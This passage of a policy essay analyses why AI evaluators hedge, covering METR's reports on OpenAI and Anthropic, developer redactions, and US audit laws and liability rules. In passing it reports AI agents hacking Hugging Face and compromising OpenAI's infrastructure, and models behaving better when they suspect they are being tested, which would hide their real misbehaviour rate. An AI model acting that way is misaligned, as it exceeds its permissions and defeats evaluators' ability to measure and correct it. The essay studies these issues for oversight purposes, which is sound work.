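New York's statute is clearly responsible for much of how narrow the audits there were. Nearly every audit reported on exactly the groups listed in the law and left out age and disability. Fear of lawsuits isn't needed to explain this, since auditors were delivering what the law required. But the law did not forbid further testing. An employer that wanted to know whether its software rejected older applicants could have paid to find out, so employers' choices are partly responsible too. If a law lists particular tests for AI models, evaluators will probably run those tests and few others.

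The client's influence is easiest to see at X. FTI and BDO audited the company under the same law while the same investigation was open, but only FTI gave conclusions on the duties in question. The law therefore did not force BDO to withhold such conclusions, and X got a report without them by changing auditors. The case does not show why BDO follows the industry group's guidance. BDO may fear a lawsuit, agree with the argument about unseen evidence or want to avoid upsetting clients.

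The effect of missing standards is harder to separate from the effect of liability. The first platform auditors found fault somewhere in nearly every report but hardly ever on systemic risk, even though the same firms were working under the same law. The obvious explanation is that they had no settled benchmark for judging systemic risk, but fear of liability would have produced the same pattern, because a regulator or court is most likely to overrule an opinion on a vague duty.

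There is no direct evidence that auditors' own liability narrowed the audits under either law. Albert infers that it did for the platform audits from the pattern of disclaimers. For New York, Groves and colleagues mention legal risks to auditors, but these come from privacy and anti-hacking laws, not from reaching a wrong conclusion. Liability was not one of the four main themes of their interviews, so the auditors may have worried about it without bringing it up.

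The Commission could easily learn more about the reason for the disclaimers. If it shared the relevant evidence with auditors and the disclaimers then disappeared, the industry group's explanation would look right. If they disappeared only after the Commission promised not to penalise auditors for good-faith conclusions it later rejected, fear of liability would be the better explanation.

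## What AI evaluators' reports say now

AI evaluators mostly work under voluntary agreements with developers, and courts have had very little influence on how they write. There seems to be no well-known case of anyone suing an AI evaluator over a report, though some evaluators may have faced threats or settled privately, which could easily stay out of the news. Current reports are therefore a useful baseline. If a law later makes evaluators easier to sue, anyone who blames it for hedging will have to show that reports have become more cautious than they already are.

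Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm, announced that it had advised METR, an AI evaluator, on structuring and negotiating the agreements for a risk assessment of four AI companies. Such agreements have to settle who can see and publish what, so taking legal advice on them doesn't show that METR was worried about lawsuits. METR has more to lose than a small research group, though. METR's *Updates* records about $71m in funding commitments over six months in 2026. In Dye's model, a wealthier certifier has more reason to fear a claim, although funding commitments are not the same as money already received.

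### Plenty about limits, little about pay or access

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers or outside evaluators. On each of nine topics, a report got 2 points for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. The scores measure how fully a report described the evaluation, so a report on a badly run evaluation could score well. For example, an evaluator whose work had no outside review could get full marks for saying so and explaining why.

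The 20 reports scored highest on the limits of the evaluation, with an average of 1.30, and 18 of them discussed at least some limits. They scored lowest, with an average of 0.15, on what Staufer and colleagues call integrity, which covers how the developer or evaluator arranged the selection and payment of the testers. Access and resources, such as the model version, computing power and time available, averaged 0.35.

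Seven of the reports came from outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, and government AI safety institutes (AISIs). The table gives their scores on these three topics.

| Report, in Staufer and colleagues' sample | Limits | Access and resources | Selection and payment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Apollo Research, 2024 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| UK AISI, 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
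| METR on OpenAI's o1, 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| METR on Claude, 2024 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| AISI on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| AISI on OpenAI's o1, 2024 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| METR update, 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The seven reports by outside evaluators averaged 1.7 on limits, compared with about 1.1 for the 13 reports that developers wrote. Only three reports scored anything for selection and payment, all of them by developers.

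An evaluator worried mainly about lawsuits would probably have written more about its access, because a statement like "We had ten days and could only use the API" would help excuse anything it missed. Four of the seven reports give no such details, which suggests that they weren't written with lawsuits in mind. But the developers' contracts may also have kept the terms of access confidential.

The sample is small, and each score depends on someone's judgment of what counts as comprehensive. A high score for discussing limits can also make a report look better than it is, because evaluators and developers usually discussed limits in general terms and seldom connected them to particular choices of method. One paper by the developer Cohere explained in detail how its prompts, its choice of languages and the difficulty of repeating its tests might have affected the results. An OpenAI report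 on one of its own models mentioned only things OpenAI had been unable to test, such as the model's handling of classified information, and described no substantial weaknesses in the tests OpenAI did run.

Staufer and colleagues want evaluators to use an "audit card" that covers all nine topics under standard headings. METR's 2026 reports contain much of what the earlier ones left out, particularly about access, payment and the developer's rights over the text.

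### METR's terms at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' records. Two worked for METR, and the third, from the research group Redwood Research, was under contract with METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access.

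The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training and a later one in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded how OpenAI was conducting its internal investigation and what it planned to change. METR did not see OpenAI's own account of the incident before it was published and had no mandate to check it.

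METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. OpenAI withheld some figures and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100, so the public version paraphrases some of them and marks the paraphrases with brackets.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. That is less than 1% of METR's recent funding commitments, so METR could presumably have paid for the models. It could not have bought the agents' transcripts anywhere else. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* similarly distinguishes resources an evaluator controls from resources a provider can withdraw. It says an evaluator controls a philanthropic grant but only partly controls credits from a provider.

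METR disclosed in a footnote that the researchers knew a damaging report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. METR also depends on good working relationships with these companies. Both concerns affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stood by its substantive conclusions.

This is leniency rather than defensive assurance, since METR was trying to preserve access for itself and others. The disclosure is unusually frank, but readers can't use it to correct the report because they don't know whether the researchers changed an adjective or dropped a paragraph.

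Another of METR's caveats led to better evidence. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and they returned for two more days to resolve them. In their second report, they noted that the records were incomplete, so OpenAI invited them back again and supplied a fuller set. METR believed the broader data greatly strengthened the final report.

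In the earlier worked example, an evaluator used caveats to avoid the cost of further testing. Here the caveats led to further work because they identified a specific gap and reached the only company that could fill it, early enough for it to do so. Publishing a sentence about incomplete data would have protected METR just as well, but it would not have produced the missing transcripts.

### Blunt findings without a threat of lawsuits

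Evaluators seem willing to criticise developers without a legal threat. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

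Part of Anthropic's case was a survey about the use of its models inside the company. METR thought the survey was little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's other main objection was that AI might greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of the work, and that this too could be dangerous.

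METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Since the model's release, METR's own tests had found no sign that it could automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. If METR had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed.

METR gave separate opinions of the risk and of Anthropic's argument, and explained why they differed. A hedging evaluator could have written only "we were unable to fully verify the developer's assessment", which would be true and hard to attack in court. METR also published a second review that covered the changes Anthropic was expected to make, but recommended that readers use the original, so Anthropic could correct its report without erasing the criticism.

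The May review is only a moderate test of METR's willingness to report unwelcome findings. Both sides agreed on the main conclusion, which made the criticism easier for them to accept. A finding that Opus 4.6 was too dangerous to use would have strained the relationship far more.

In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

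METR used "plausible" to question the developer's position on a specific threshold at a specific date. The word may sound like legal caution, but whether METR was hedging depends on its evidence. "Plausible" was accurate if the evidence was mixed, but too weak if the evidence clearly showed that the models had crossed the threshold.

### What companies can remove from a report

Readers often can't settle that question, because the developer decides how much of the evidence they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the November review, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its general conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

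Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This is credible, since rivals would want to know which methods were speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted important evidence, and it included a table of what it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Readers cannot check how uncertain the evidence was without seeing it.

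The companies had different rights in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored these models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start running on their own on a small scale without permission, but could not yet make such an operation hard to shut down.

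The companies could not veto this report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements that had required their approval. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the project, and METR would not mention that it had taken part. The report names four companies, and readers cannot tell whether another joined and then left after seeing a draft it disliked.

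Companies could also redact or anonymize private information. METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

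Leaving out a claim you can't properly defend is usually good practice. But an evaluator who needs the company's cooperation may demand stronger proof for unflattering claims than for flattering ones. If METR would print "the monitoring worked well" based on two interviews but needed ten for "the monitoring worked badly", the report would be too favourable even if every sentence in it were true.

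Redactions can be harmless. In March 2026, METR reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It saw the full text and assessed each of the five redactions, four of which Anthropic had labelled as protecting intellectual property (METR, 2026). One of those four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it qualified this for part of one passage.

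### Closer access at Anthropic

Anthropic changed its arrangements with METR in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It said it could not publish all safety-relevant information because some would help attackers or competitors, so outside evaluators would examine that information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

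EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team's six members were using Anthropic's equipment and workspace. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quoted more of the terms. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. It gave up any right to veto publication and could require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, details of how its models are built and confidential communications with its lawyers. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

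These terms are stricter on Anthropic than the ones METR described three weeks later, which let the company redact any non-public information. Timing may explain the difference. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October, so the November reports could have come from work that began under an older agreement. One of the narrower categories, "how its models are built", could still cover a great deal. METR's next reports on Anthropic should show whether the narrowing makes much difference.

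Better access should let evaluators check things they previously had to assume, so their reports need fewer caveats. But it may also make them more reluctant to upset the developer hosting them. Anthropic itself argued that evaluators should not own shares in a developer or depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works in the developer's offices and on its laptops can hardly avoid some operational dependence.

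Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR had too few staff and Anthropic could take away any powers it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argued that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw if they applied to it.

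Gyges wrote a month before the October terms, which address part of the criticism by banning vetoes. The point about revocable access still applies. Anthropic could end METR's access to its offices much faster than any plaintiff could win a lawsuit, which helps explain why METR writes so much about its relationships with developers and so little about courts.

### Why each caveat is there

The table sorts the main limits in these reports by the cause that seems most important. The reports differ in length and purpose, so the number of rows for each cause doesn't measure how common it is.

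| Limit on the report | Where it appears | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model may have suspected that it was in a test | METR, March 2026 | Scientific uncertainty |
| Much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations | METR, November 2026 | Scientific uncertainty |
| Often-unreliable AI agents did much of the analysis, because there was too much data to read | METR, August 2026 | Scientific uncertainty, made worse by limited time |
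| The datasets lacked a small part of the agents' activity | METR, August 2026 | Limited access |
| Earlier and later incidents were out of scope | METR, August 2026 | Developer's control |
| Readers can't see most of the strongest evidence | METR, November 2026 | Developer's control |
| Companies could leave without any public mention | METR, early 2026 | Working relationship |
| METR left out some unflattering claims | METR, early 2026 | Working relationship |
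| Concern about future cooperation affected the drafting | METR, August 2026 | Working relationship |

Some rows could fit in other categories. For example, METR explained that it had offered the option of silent withdrawal partly to maintain good relations, although the option looks like a form of control by the developer.

None of the stated reasons is METR's own legal risk. The executive summaries of METR's March and May reviews and of the Frontier Risk Report also have nothing like the clause British auditors adopted after the Bannerman case to disclaim responsibility to outside readers. METR's contracts with developers could still contain other protections that the public doesn't see.

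An evaluator may not disclose that it hedged for legal reasons. METR has admitted that it softened some judgment calls to protect its relationships, which is embarrassing for an organisation that offers independent evaluations. That admission makes it less likely that METR is hiding a comparable amount of legal caution. But legal caution would be riskier to admit, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use a statement that METR had weakened a warning to avoid being sued.

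A legal motive is easiest to imagine in the row on unflattering claims. "Solidly defensible" is a sensible standard for a scientist, but a lawyer would also apply it to a statement that might provoke a company to sue. METR linked these omissions to its working relationships, and there is no particular reason to doubt this.

The developer's legal risk is a more visible influence. The October terms let Anthropic remove confidential communications with its lawyers, and those may concern the incidents the public would most like to understand. New York employers had a similar reason to keep unfavourable bias audits private.

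METR's evaluations might offer a more direct way to measure the effect of working relationships. METR lists 15 model evaluations published between 2023 and September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from the Chinese families DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. If METR criticised those models more freely than equally capable ones from its partners, that would suggest that the relationships matter. The comparison would be rough, because METR had less inside information about the Chinese models and would have needed extra caveats for that reason alone.

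All of these 2026 reports come from one evaluator, METR, which takes no payment for this work. A commercial firm with shareholders and an insurer might already be more worried about lawsuits. METR's reports show that an evaluator can write bluntly and with many caveats when it faces no serious legal threat, but not how typical that is.

### Caveats that accuracy requires

Some caveats belong in a report even if nobody could sue over it. The most important current example concerns models that recognise when they are being tested. In its March 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 enabling a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR's main disagreement was about how much Anthropic's alignment assessment could detect, because the model might have behaved better when it suspected it was being tested.

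Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 5% of runs when it believes the task is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of the evaluator's runs, the evaluator will see misbehaviour in 1% of runs, although the rate in ordinary use is close to 5%. Reporting the 1% without the 80% would badly mislead readers, even though the evaluator had counted correctly.

METR raised the problem with Opus 4.6 because it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, which suggested that there might be more. It recommended a deeper investigation of whether the model was recognising tests and whether it could disguise bad reasoning. METR also said that it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Readers learn from this caveat that the test results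 may be too reassuring, what other evidence makes up for this and what Anthropic could do about it.

Weak elicitation needs the same treatment. An evaluator usually limits how much text a model can read and write while it attempts a task. If the model was still making progress when it reached the limit, the result is only a lower bound on its ability, and it might do much better with a higher limit. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote on the forum LessWrong that METR originally chose a limit of 2 million tokens (small chunks of text) because this seemed high enough not to hold models back. Sato mostly did not expect a higher limit to improve the results much, but acknowledged that the choice might be out of date and that a colleague was working on a new estimate.

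That is a good caveat, although it appeared in an online discussion. Another evaluator could run the same tasks with 10 million tokens and find out whether the limit affected the results.

Other uncertainty is harder to remove. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, pointed out that researchers have not agreed on how to test whether a powerful AI system might try to weaken human control. Good results on alignment tests may only show that training taught a model how to pass them. Cotra, one of the METR researchers in the OpenAI investigation but writing in a personal capacity, thought most of AI companies' safety claims were too vague to verify or disprove. An evaluator asked to confirm such a claim has to either be vague too or explain what a clearer claim would look like.

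### Telling a useful caveat from a protective one

The same sentence can inform readers and protect the evaluator. METR was right to include its warning about models that recognise tests, but it could also point to that warning in its defence if Opus 4.6 later caused serious harm. In Mong and Roebuck's experiment, an added warning made participants less inclined to sue, and they could not know whether the auditor had included it for their benefit. Readers are therefore better off asking what information a caveat adds than guessing why the evaluator wrote it.

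One way to tell whether a caveat is informative is to imagine it in a report on a different model. To take two invented examples, "AI evaluation is a developing science, and results may not reflect real-world performance" could appear in any report, while "The model reached our token limit in 14 of 50 attempts, so its true success rate is probably higher" describes a particular test. A reader learns from the second caveat which result to distrust, in which direction and roughly by how much, and can ask for those 14 attempts to be run again with a higher limit.

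Standard wording can still be informative if the evaluator sometimes has to write something different. METR puts a redaction summary at the top of its reports. In August, METR stated there that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from what the text noted. In November, it disclosed there that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. Since METR evidently discloses important redactions when it has to, readers have more reason to trust the August statement. The British auditors' disclaimer never changes, so it isn't informative in this way.

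Evaluators should explain why a report's scope is limited and name whoever limited it. METR wrote that OpenAI had set the dates for its investigation. If METR had written only that the report "covers the period from June 26 to July 13", a reader might have assumed METR considered incidents outside those dates unimportant.

Cautious conclusions, such as METR's "plausible" or an evaluator's "we cannot rule out significant assistance", are the hardest cases. Readers need to see the results behind them to judge whether they are too cautious. Cotra argued that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own view and companies can't get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Publishing the evidence would also expose excessive caution. If the results show a model failing 98 of 100 well-designed tasks, and the evaluator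 concludes only that it cannot rule out a serious danger, readers can see the gap and ask for an explanation.

Cotra believed that a careful reader of the August investigation could interpret the incident about as well as its authors, even though METR had not published its prompts or code. A reader of the November assessment is in a much weaker position, because the redactions make it hard to tell whether METR's uncertainty was scientific, diplomatic or legal. A developer that redacts evidence for ordinary commercial reasons can therefore make it easier for an evaluator to hedge unnoticed.

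In Staufer and colleagues' sample, 18 of the 20 reports already discussed limits, so counting caveats would not reveal much about the effect of a new liability law. A change in how evaluators state their findings would be more worrying. In May, METR wrote that a developer's report did not support its conclusion. Under a liability law, evaluators might run the same tests but write that they had been unable to confirm the conclusion instead.

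## AI audit laws and the rules that would make hedging costly

METR wrote its reports voluntarily, with access that the developers chose to give. From 2028 some AI audits will be compulsory, and lawmakers are deciding what auditors must examine, who reads the results and what happens to an auditor that makes a mistake. Those choices can encourage or discourage hedging.

### What Illinois will ask of an auditor

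On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first US law to require yearly audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to companies with more than $500m in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it has done so.

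The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", a phrase the Act does not define. If a developer promises to test every new model for bioweapons risk before release, but tests nine on time and the tenth two weeks after release, one auditor could reasonably call that substantial compliance and another a material deviation. The developer also writes much of the standard it is audited against, as platforms do under the EU's Digital Services Act. A framework that promises testing "where appropriate" is much easier to comply with than one that promises six weeks of testing.

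An auditor could treat all this as a check of documents and never prompt the model. But the requirements under audit include a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer has announced that its model can't help build a bioweapon, an auditor can hardly judge that statement without testing the model or closely examining someone else's tests. The Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a defensive auditor can limit itself to checking whether the developer had grounds for what it said. That takes less work and requires fewer judgments that could turn out to be wrong.

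The auditor is entitled to unredacted access to all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets, but they could leave an auditor who is sued four years later without the notes it needs to defend its work. That risk gives the auditor more reason to protect itself in the wording of the report.

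The report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to two state offices. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer's permitted redactions still apply.

The developer faces penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The Act has no rule on the auditor's own liability and leaves existing law in place, so a victim could still try to sue the auditor for ordinary negligence. The lead auditor must also sign the report "certifying the results of the audit". American accountants began to avoid the word "certify" after *Ultramares*, and AI auditors' lawyers will probably want to add qualifications to it.

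The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. That risk gives developers a reason to press for mild findings.

### Voluntary schemes in California and Connecticut

California's governor signed two bills on AI audits on September 9, 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

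An earlier version of one of them, SB 813, would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) criticised that shield and mistakenly described the bill as having failed. The essay appeared on July 29, and the legislature passed the bill a month later without the shield.

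GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law's final text. A state agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The agency must also write procedures for removing an IVO for reasons such as misrepresentations in its audit reports or poor documentation. Each IVO will report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance. The law doesn't require anyone to publish what an IVO finds about a particular model.

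SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO. A developer that hires one gets some help in court, because an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its AI system. SB 813 has no special rule for lawsuits against the IVO.

A hedged report would help such a developer less. If the evaluator had written "we cannot rule out significant assistance to attackers", the victims' lawyer would read that sentence to the jury. Evaluators who hedge may therefore lose some business under California's rule, but this is because the rule rewards favourable reports, whether or not they are accurate.

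The companion law sets up a registry, and from 2029 only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state AI law, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The client gets the report, which must include a signed statement that the audit followed the Act. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a client during an audit. An earlier version would also have stopped them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. The state can remove an auditor from the registry and refer it to the attorney general, but the digest includes no rule on damages. A pure test of dangerous capabilities may fall outside the registry unless the developer needs it to comply with state law.

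Connecticut has a pilot scheme in which a state department may approve up to five IVOs. As Weil describes it, their certification will help a company in court but won't shield it completely, so the pressure for favourable reports should be similar to California's. Virginia legislators may consider a licensing bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

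### The federal bill and its immunity clause

A bill in Congress would go much further than the state laws. Two House members proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

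The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of audit. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The very largest, with over $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. "Adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to compare the two, so an IVO would be tempted to hedge.

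Some of the rules would make hedging harder. The IVO would have to report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and a Commerce Department official at the same time. It would have to describe any material limit on its access or scope, and certify that it had left out nothing material. The developer would then explain how it planned to fix the problems, and the IVO would have seven days to sign an opinion on whether the fixes were adequate, which would be difficult if it had only recommended "further testing".

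The bill would also remove almost all of the IVO's liability for misses. After a catastrophe, nobody could sue a licensed IVO that had assessed the model, except over death or serious injury that the IVO had caused by wilful misconduct. A company that lost $2bn in a cyberattack with no injuries would apparently have no claim against the IVO, even if the IVO had lied in its report. IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that a June draft already included a shield for IVOs. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) does not mention the immunity.

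The immunity covers only losses from a catastrophe. A developer that lost money because of a false alarm could still sue, since no catastrophe would have occurred. So under this bill, the threat of a lawsuit would mostly discourage warnings.

The licensing rules have the opposite effect. The Commerce Department must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safety measures, unless the IVO had reported the relevant weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, praised the bill for making verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", though that accountability would come almost entirely through the licence.

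The formula for going-concern warnings shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose an IVO's licence is worth $30m in future profits, a false alarm costs it $0.5m in goodwill, and it always loses the licence after a miss. It would then profit from flagging any weakness with more than a 1.6% chance of being real (0.5 / 30.5). Each report might list 60 possible weaknesses. The bill limits the incentive somewhat, because a vague entry without an adequate fix would not save the licence.

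The table compares the main rules.

| Law or bill | What the auditor examines | Who gets the report | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Compliance with the Act, including the developer's own framework | Developer; redacted copy for officials and the public | Ordinary law applies to the auditor |
| California SB 813 | Whatever the client hires the IVO to assess | No rule on publishing findings | Ordinary law applies to the IVO; the audit can help the developer |
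| California AB 1405 | Compliance with state AI law | Client | No special rule in the digest |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Developer; redacted copy for officials and the public | Ordinary law applies to the auditor |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Whether safety measures are adequate | Developer and Commerce Department together; redacted copy for the public | IVO immune after a catastrophe, with a narrow exception |

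The federal bill could also replace the Illinois audit before it starts. One of its clauses would stop states from imposing new audit duties on frontier developers, and Rep. Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among those the clause targets.

### Who should bear the loss

Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, which would legally protect evaluators that test in good faith under disclosed rules, follow best practice and handle sensitive findings responsibly. A court could check afterwards whether an evaluator had met these conditions. Brundage and colleagues reject blanket immunity, and they want to avoid leaving neither the developer nor the evaluator liable for harm within the scope of the audit. The FRONTIER Act avoids this because its immunity clause doesn't protect the developer, but the clause would protect careless IVOs as well as careful ones.

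Weil, a law professor also listed as a co-author of that proposal, wants to require developers to buy liability insurance so that insurers bear the loss. The insurer would assess the model itself or hire an evaluator. Weil's main worry is that an IVO has good reason to be lenient when the developer chooses and pays it. An insurer loses money on claims if it underestimates a risk, and loses the client to a cheaper rival if it overestimates the risk. Weil points out that in the 1890s, fire insurers backed the laboratory now called UL because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment.

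Insurance could also reduce hedging. An insurer has to set a price, and a statement like "we cannot rule out significant assistance" gives it little to base one on. Weil expects insurers to charge more when a risk is ambiguous, so developers would prefer evaluators whose reports settled questions. If insurers were the main readers, hedging would presumably lose an evaluator more business than in the earlier worked example.

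This works much less well for extreme risks. A pandemic that began with AI-designed germs would bankrupt the insurer whatever premium it had charged, and Weil accepts that insurers have no more at stake in such cases than paid auditors do. These are among the dangers that evaluators are most often asked to look for. Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, with public oversight of whatever the premium does not cover. Insurers might also refuse to sell the cover, as many did to EWS1 assessors.

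The two proposals are compatible. An insurer could hire the evaluator, and a conditional safe harbour could protect the evaluator from bankruptcy if it missed a problem in good faith. The insurer would still stop using an evaluator whose reports were often wrong, whether they missed problems or raised false alarms.

### Fixed forms of opinion

Neither proposal controls what the evaluator writes. Company auditors must choose from a few standard opinions, which their profession tightened between 1939 and 1962 as auditors found ways around each rule. An AI law could similarly allow only three conclusions: the model reaches a threshold, it does not, or the evaluator cannot tell. An evaluator that chose the last would have to explain why, name a test that would settle the question, and report any evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

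Illinois requires only a "description" of whether the developer complied. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department prescribe the format of reports, so officials could introduce fixed opinions without another vote in Congress.

The evidence from Europe is discouraging. The Digital Services Act gives auditors three possible conclusions, but several auditors declined to give any of them on the most important duties. A fixed set of conclusions also hides differences of degree. If the threshold is success in 20% of attempts, a model that succeeds in 19% gets the same opinion as one that always fails, so the evaluator should report the measured result alongside the opinion.

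### Refusing incomplete audits

A US public company has to file audited accounts, and the SEC does not accept them if the auditor qualified its opinion because it could not do all the necessary work. If the SEC won't accept a company's accounts because the company kept the auditor out of a warehouse, the company can fix the problem by letting the auditor in.

Under the same rule for AI, an incomplete evaluation would not satisfy the developer's legal duty. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to describe any limits on its access, but it has no rule disqualifying the resulting report. A developer could therefore accept an embarrassing disclosure and continue to withhold access.

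The SEC's rule applies to every public company, so there is no comparison group and it is hard to measure how much the rule improves audits. The rule also depends on a shared definition of a complete audit. Without one, a developer and an evaluator could agree on two days of API testing and call that complete.

Regulators should let evaluators publish partial work. METR's investigation at OpenAI was incomplete, but publishing it still benefited the public. A good rule would allow such a report to be published but give the developer no legal credit for it.

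### Voiding disclaimers

Britain's Companies Act 2006 already voids most disclaimers of an auditor's liability to the company it audits. An auditor can negotiate a cap on that liability, but the shareholders have to approve it, and a court will enforce it only as far as it is fair and reasonable.

The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which covers disclaimers more widely, prevents a business from using one to escape liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. For other losses, the disclaimer has to be reasonable. An AI evaluator's disclaimer might therefore work against a bank, as Grant Thornton's did, but not against the family of someone killed in an attack. The family would first have to persuade a court that the evaluator owed them a duty of care, which could be the harder part.

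Voiding disclaimers may not change much, since ACCA's insurance brokers didn't expect the British clause to affect premiums directly. An evaluator could also switch to vaguer wording or a narrower scope. A badly drafted ban could remove honest caveats that readers need, such as a note that the evaluator tested the model without internet access.

### A defence for work that meets a standard

A law could instead exempt evaluators from damages for an honest miss if they followed a published testing method. In the earlier worked example, a complete defence of this kind made thorough testing worthwhile at much lower damages. PAS 9980 gives fire-safety assessors such a method. Frakes and Jena's results for doctors suggest that a more demanding standard can improve care.

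AI evaluation has no such method. The Transparency Coalition considers a voluntary 2023 framework from NIST, the US standards agency, to be the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk. It covers how organisations should manage risk but doesn't specify how many attempts an evaluator should give a model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend.

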